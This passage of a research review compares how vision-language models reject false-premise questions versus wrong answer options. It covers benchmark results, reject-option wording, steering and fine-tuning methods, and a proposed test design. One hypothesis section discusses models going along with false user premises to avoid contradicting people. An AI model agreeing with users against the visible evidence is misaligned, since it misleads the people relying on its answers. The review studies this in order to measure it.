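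The agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because many of the models belong to the same families and a wrong image is often much more obvious than a plausible wrong answer. Among the benchmarks that cover both error types, only MedVH and Multi-Med separately test false premises about otherwise suitable images, and their results disagree.

Only MedVH reports a false rejection ratio, and only for answers, where the models rejected 60% of the correct ones. Without the same figure for sound questions, a higher score on hallucinated questions may just mean that the models reject questions more readily. Miyai and colleagues' paired scores largely avoid this problem, so they are the best evidence for a real difference, although they compare absent answers with wrong images rather than with false premises.

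Versions of GPT-4 with vision were better at rejecting hallucinated questions than hallucinated answers in all three benchmarks from 2024. LLaVA-1.5 was too, by a wide margin, in Wu and colleagues' test and in Multi-Med. The reverse was true in MedVH, where it chose "None of the above" for 47.8% of the questions whose correct answer was missing from the options, but rejected no more than 2% of the questions with wrong images or false premises.

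The wording of the reject options probably explains much of LLaVA-1.5's reversal. Gu and colleagues found that the model tended to choose "None of the above" but not "This is not a suitable question for the image". When they also used "None of the above" as the reject option for wrong images and false premises, LLaVA-1.5 rejected noticeably more of them, while GPT-4V rejected fewer. The images and questions were the same, so the wording caused at least part of the gap between the two kinds of error.

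## Why the two error types may fail differently, and how to test it

The wording of the reject options caused part of the gap that Gu and colleagues found between hallucinated questions and hallucinated answers. The rest may come from the models. The table lists four ways this could happen, followed by the alternative explanation that only the tests differ.

| Explanation | What it assumes | What it predicts |
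|---|---|---|
| Premises taken for granted | Models check what a question asks more than what it assumes | A model rejects the same falsehood less often as a premise than as an answer, in every format |
| Pressure from options | A list of options pushes a model to pick one | Models reject fewer wrong answers from a list than when they judge one proposed answer |
| Agreement with the user | Models avoid contradicting people | Rejection depends on who makes the false claim |
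| Expectations from text | Models rely on what is usually true | Rejection depends on how plausible the falsehood is, and changes little if the tester removes the image |
| Differences between tests | Items differ in format, difficulty, label quality or reject options | The gap disappears once testers match these |

Several of these could be true at once.

### Checking what nobody asked about

The question "What colour is the cat's collar?" draws attention to the collar. To reject it, a model has to check whether the image contains a cat, which the question assumes.

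People often skip such checks too, through the accommodation described earlier. The philosopher David Lewis explained this in his 1979 paper "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" by comparing what people in a conversation take for granted to the score in a game. He argued that this score tends to adjust so that whatever someone says is acceptable. If a colleague mentions that she is taking her cat to the vet, her listeners start to take for granted that she has one.

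The colleague's listeners have no evidence against the cat, but a vision-language model has the photo. Ma and colleagues, who cite Lewis, note that a listener may also repair an assumption that conflicts with the evidence. In their published examples, GPT-5.4 goes along with one false assumption and challenges another. Asked about "the bus on the tracks" when the photo showed a train, the model replied that it appeared to be at a station platform. Asked about a red train when the train was green, the model objected that no red train was visible. These are selected examples, but they suggest that GPT-5.4 does not always go along with the user.

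In another example, a question about a pizza's crust wrongly placed the pizza near an oven. Qwen3.6-Plus described the crust and ignored the oven. The false detail didn't affect the answer, so a cooperative speaker might have ignored it too. This could be one reason models corrected location errors least often in FPCO-Dialog, although they may also be bad at judging positions.

If accommodation is the cause, a model should get the same fact right when asked about it directly. In PVFH-Bench, reasoning models answered the direct question correctly in more than two thirds of the cases where they failed a "where" question.

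*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares falsehoods that a question asks about with falsehoods that it takes for granted, using five answer options for both. Some questions ask whether several things are in the image, such as a cat and a pillar, when only the cat is there. The correct option is "no" followed by what is there. These questions are sound, and "yes" is a hallucinated answer to them. Other questions begin with "what" and describe an object with one false attribute.

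The main score is paired accuracy, on which random guessing would score 4%. On the benchmark's human-labelled scenes, InternVL-3.5-14B scored 68.1% on questions asking about attributes and 21.8% on questions containing a false assumption about an attribute. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 77.3% and 58.2%, respectively.

The gap fits the idea that models don't check premises, but the "what" questions differ in other ways. A model has to identify an unnamed object to answer the sound version, so part of the gap could come from the sound questions being harder to answer. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that people didn't check every item.

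Many of the "what" questions also still make sense without the false detail. *When Vision AI Hallucinates Details* (2026), the Munich Center for Machine Learning's summary of the work, gives the example "What object is beside the chair with wooden legs?" If the legs are metal, a model can still name the object beside the chair. In one test item, InternVL-3.5-14B answered "bear" to a question that misdescribed a rock, and "bear" may have been the correct answer to the question without the false detail.

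Difficulty alone can produce a gap of similar size. In a preliminary experiment, Xiao and colleagues asked yes/no questions that each contained one false detail, and made the description around it longer and longer. InternVL-3.5-14B correctly answered "no" about 80% of the time with the shortest descriptions and about 20% with the longest, although every question asked openly about the false detail. The correct answer was always "no", so the model may have become more inclined to say "yes" to long descriptions rather than worse at noticing the error.

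### Pressure to answer, agreement and expectations

An instruction to choose an option can suppress both types of rejection. *CLIP-UP* (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025) retested Miyai and colleagues' absent answers and wrong images on six models. InternVL3-8B rejected none of either kind when instructed to reply directly with the letter of the correct option. Without that instruction, it rejected 37% of the absent answers and 44% of the wrong images.

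Vardi and colleagues suggest that models tend to answer everything because most of the questions in their training data are answerable. That would make models reject both hallucinated questions and hallucinated answers less often, so it doesn't explain a gap between the two rejection rates unless the training data contained more examples of one error than the other.

A tendency to agree with the user could also contribute to both types of error. A user who asks about the cat's collar seems to believe that there is a cat, and one who proposes "blue" seems to believe that the sofa is blue. But nobody endorses any of the options in an ordinary multiple-choice test, so this tendency can't easily explain why models avoid "None of the above". The follow-up test for sycophancy described earlier doesn't resolve this question, because it never varied who made the claim.

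A model that has learned from text what usually appears on a sofa might accept a false mention of a cat there more readily than one of an elephant, whether the mention is in a question or an answer. This tendency would produce a gap between the two error types if testers chose more plausible falsehoods for one than for the other.

### Crossing the error type with the format

Suppose a tester presents both kinds of error in two formats, once with open replies and once with a reject option.

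| Format | Hallucinated questions rejected | Hallucinated answers rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open reply | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Reject option | 65% | 70% | 5 points |

The reject option adds 35 points for questions and 10 for answers, so 25 points of the original 30-point gap depend on the format. With 200 independent items per ratio, the 95% interval for that 25-point reduction is about 12 to 38 points. The interval for the remaining 5-point gap is −4 to 14, so there may be no gap left.

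Testing both error types with open replies would suggest that models are much worse at rejecting hallucinated questions than hallucinated answers. Testing both with a reject option would show hardly any difference. Testing questions with open replies and answers with a reject option would show a 40-point gap, larger than in either format alone.

This result wouldn't rule out accommodation. A reject option hints that something may be wrong, which could prompt the model to check a premise it would otherwise accept. The effect of the format would then reflect how the model fails, and the 30-point gap would be real for users who ask questions without such a hint.

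Testing the model on sound questions would show whether the hint improved its judgement. Suppose it wrongly rejected 5% of sound questions in open replies and 40% with the reject option. Its false rejections would have risen by 35 points, as much as its correct rejections, and its balanced accuracy would be 62.5% in both formats.

Vardi and colleagues' results provide a real comparison, although all their items with absent answers are multiple choice. The table shows the share of items that each model rejected in every order of the options.

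| Model | Absent answer, no hint | Wrong image, no hint | Absent answer, reject option | Wrong image, reject option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2% | 0% | 49% | 27% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 24% | 45% | 18% | 46% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2% | 0% | 23% | 64% |
| InternVL3-1B | 6% | 3% | 37% | 26% |
| InternVL3-8B | 37% | 44% | 51% | 75% |
| Ovis2-16B | 44% | 46% | 54% | 87% |

Here the reject option widened the gap for all six models, the opposite of what happened in the invented example. The wider gap was in favour of absent answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-1B, and in favour of wrong images for the other four. Without the option, three of the models rejected almost nothing, so a gap had little chance to appear.

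The option's wording also differed, as it had in Miyai and colleagues' tests. The version for wrong images ("The image and question are irrelevant") states the exact fault. The larger gaps could come from the different wording, the models, or both. Vardi and colleagues point out that a real system wouldn't know in advance which fault to name.

### Steering a model towards rejection

Changing a model and measuring each error type again gives another kind of evidence. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dr. No* by altering activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary in this study had 32,768 features.

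To find features linked to rejection, the team built 5,000 answerable questions and 20,000 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions were divided equally between wrong images, absent objects, other false premises and missing answers. The team then looked for features that were more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" than when it correctly answered a sound question. While the model reads the prompt, Dr. No changes its activations as follows:

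new activation = old activation + g × α × (A − C)

A is the sum of the directions for three features linked to rejection, and C is the sum for three features linked to answering. α sets the strength. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and rises when the rejection features are already active, which limits the effect on sound questions.

CLIP-UP gives the vision-language model information from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. For each option, CLIP-UP combines the question and the option into one text, converts the text and the image into vectors, and multiplies the vectors element by element. The right option should match the image well if the item is sound, but no option should if the answer is missing or the image is wrong. A small trained layer converts the results into an extra input for the vision-language model.

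The table compares each model before and after adding the version of CLIP-UP that leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Each accuracy column shows accuracy on the sound counterparts of the items in the column before it.

| Model and method | Absent answers rejected | Accuracy on sound items | Wrong images rejected | Accuracy on sound items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, unchanged | 32.3% | 81.1% | 78.1% | 76.3% |
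| LLaVA-1.6-7B, Dr. No | 40.9% | 80.4% | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, unchanged | 46.9% | 88.3% | 44.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Dr. No | 70.7% | 82.3% | 73.6% | 85.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unchanged | 1.7% | 69.0% | 0.3% | 63.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLIP-UP | 67.7% | 61.2% | 82.6% | 58.4% |
| InternVL3-8B, unchanged | 37.1% | 88.2% | 43.5% | 86.8% |
| InternVL3-8B, CLIP-UP | 80.0% | 86.2% | 96.6% | 84.0% |

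On the same benchmark, before steering, LLaVA-1.6 had a 46-point gap between the two error types and Qwen3.5 had almost none, so the gap depends on the model as well as the test.

Both methods improved rejection of both error types but somewhat reduced accuracy on sound items. Dr. No lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy by six points on the sound counterparts of absent-answer items, but by only one point on the sound counterparts of wrong-image items.

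With Dr. No, LLaVA-1.6's rejection rate rose by 12.1 points for incompatible answer sets, 8.6 for absent answers and 6.5 for wrong images. This only partly matches Hasanov and colleagues' description of the gains as strongest when the image, question or options are incompatible and more limited for absent answers, since the gain was larger for absent answers than for wrong images.

With LLaVA-1.6, Dr. No had a paired accuracy of 30.2% on absent answers, compared with 41.3% for a simpler method that discards answers to which the model assigned a low probability. On wrong images, Dr. No scored 57.6% and the simpler method 54.7%. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that different sources of unanswerability may need different control signals.

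There are reasons to doubt the comparison on wrong images. Discarding answers can't increase the number of sound questions a model answers correctly, yet the published accuracy on those questions rose from 76.3% to 78.3%, so the two runs probably differed in some other way. With Qwen3.5, the best uncertainty-based methods beat Dr. No on both absent answers and wrong images.

The team's method for finding features may also have favoured faulty questions and images over absent answers. Three quarters of the unanswerable questions had a faulty question or image, and the team kept only the unanswerable questions that LLaVA-1.6 already rejected. If the model missed most of the absent answers in this set too, few of them would have influenced the choice of features.

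CLIP-UP's results suggest that models often have the information they need to reject an item but don't use it. Vardi and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 with an extra input that was the same for every item and so carried no information about them. Its average paired accuracy across the three kinds of unsolvable item rose from 4.9% to 45.3%, while CLIP-UP reached 51.2%. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on CLIP's comparison of text and image. The model must have used what it could already extract from the items, although the published average doesn't show whether this was equally true of each error type.

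Accuracy on sound questions can fall much more when the questions are open-ended. On RGQA, a set of matched pairs, CLIP-UP raised LLaVA-1.5's rejection of hallucinated questions from 11.1% to 77.1%, but its accuracy on sound questions fell from 68.4% to 39.7%. A second version, which also fine-tunes the language model, rejected 60.6% of hallucinated questions and answered 57.6% of sound ones correctly. These tests don't measure rejection of hallucinated answers, because open-ended questions have no list of options from which the correct answer could be missing.

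### Training on one kind of falsehood

FINER-Tuning, the training method from *FINER*, uses direct preference optimisation. For each question, the model sees one reply to prefer and one to avoid, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(0.1 × [D(trained model) − D(original model)])

where D is the log probability of the preferred reply minus that of the other reply, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred reply more strongly than it originally did. The training set includes sound questions as well as false ones.

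Xiao and colleagues trained InternVL-3.5-8B on one kind of question at a time, with 160,000 examples in each case. The table shows the resulting paired accuracy.

| Training questions | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 71.9% | 49.8% | 25.5% |
| Objects | 78.8% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 28.7% |
| Attributes | 71.3% | 76.7% | 56.8% | 26.5% |
| Relations | 69.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% | 24.1% |
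| "What" questions | 75.9% | 75.3% | 55.0% | 46.5% |
| All four | 76.5% | 78.3% | 64.1% | 36.1% |

Training on relations raised the relation score by 17 points but slightly lowered the score on "what" questions. Training on attributes barely helped with "what" questions, even though the false details in those questions are also attributes. But training on "what" questions raised all four scores.

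One would expect this if rejecting an assumed falsehood requires an extra step. A model that learns to look for false premises also has to compare details with the image, but learning to make that comparison when asked gives a model no reason to question premises.

A simpler explanation is the format of the training data. The questions about objects, attributes and relations came from templates with replies that begin "Yes" or "No", whereas a language model wrote the "what" questions and their replies more freely. Training on the templates may have taught the model a form of reply that doesn't suit "what" questions. Differences of one or two percentage points mean little, because the untrained model's score on "what" questions is 25.5% in this comparison and 23.5% elsewhere in the paper.

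FINER-Tuning had few visible side effects. Average scores on six general benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points for the four models tested, and the only individual score that fell was Qwen2.5-VL's on charts (from 87.0% to 86.4%). However, these benchmarks don't count false rejections separately. A cruder method had a large side effect. Fine-tuning InternVL-3.5-8B to imitate the preferred replies, using only false questions, lowered its accuracy on a corrected version of POPE from 91.5% to 69.1%, probably because it denied that objects were present when they were.

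### If a method helped only one side

If a method doubled a model's rejection of hallucinated questions without changing its rejection of hallucinated answers or its false rejections, that would show that the two rejection scores don't depend on exactly the same things. Developers would then need something else to improve rejection of hallucinated answers.

An improvement confined to one error type wouldn't prove that the model detects the two errors with separate mechanisms. Suppose a single mechanism handles both, and the model rejects an item when its evidence of an error passes a threshold. Suppose also that this evidence is normally distributed, and that the model rejects 50% of hallucinated answers and 2% of hallucinated questions. A method that raises the evidence for every hallucinated item by half a standard deviation would increase rejection to 69% for answers but only to 6% for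 questions. In a small test, the improvement would appear to be confined to answers.

The method's training data could also explain a gain on only one error type. A model trained to choose "The image and question are irrelevant" may have learned only to pick that phrase, in which case it would not improve on items where the right choice is "None of the above".

Finding one method that improves rejection only of hallucinated questions, and another that improves rejection only of hallucinated answers, would be stronger evidence. Even then, a tester would need to show that both effects persist when the format and the reject option change.

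### A test that would separate the explanations

None of the experiments above tests both error types with the same fact, formats and reject option. A better design could start from one photo in which the brown dog on the red sofa wears a green collar and there is no cat.

| How the claim appears | Hallucinated item | Sound control |
|---|---|---|
| Taken for granted | What colour is the cat's collar? | What colour is the dog's collar? |
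| Offered for judgement | Is there a cat in the photo? Someone answered "yes". | Is there a dog in the photo? Someone answered "yes". |

Both hallucinated items depend on the same fact, that there is no cat, so the falsehood should be equally easy to see in each. People should confirm every fact, including the colour of the dog's collar. They should also answer the items, since a difference in their error rates would show that one item is harder than the other despite the shared fact.

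The tester also needs to know whether the model can see that there is no cat, and can check this by asking it to list the animals in a separate conversation. Asking "Is there a cat?" would be a poor check because it nearly repeats one of the test items, and keeping only the photos that the model got right would inflate its score for rejecting hallucinated answers.

Each item should appear in two formats. The model replies freely in one, and in the other it chooses between an ordinary reply, such as "green" or "correct", and "Something here is wrong". The reject option is then identical for both error types, and random guessing would succeed half the time on each. The tester can use the sound controls to calculate d′ and the criterion c for each error type and format. A lower d′ for questions would suggest that the model is worse at distinguishing false premises from true ones. If d′ were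 equal but c were higher for questions, the model would be more reluctant to object to a question than to an answer.

A text-only version would replace the photo with an accurate description: "A brown dog with a green collar is asleep on a red sofa. There are no other animals." If the gap remained, poor vision couldn't be its main cause, and accommodation would become more likely. The tester should also train a text classifier on the items, without the photo or description, to check whether the wording gives the answer away.

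To test whether models avoid disagreeing with users, the tester could attribute the question or the proposed answer to the user, a stranger or nobody. Models that do should reject fewer of the items attributed to the user. Replacing the cat with an elephant would show how much rejection depends on the object's plausibility.

The test would need many items, because measuring how much a gap changes between formats involves four ratios. Measuring that change to within 5 points would take about 1,540 independent items for each ratio, four times as many as measuring a single ratio to the same precision. It would take fewer if the model's replies to the same item in the two formats were strongly correlated.
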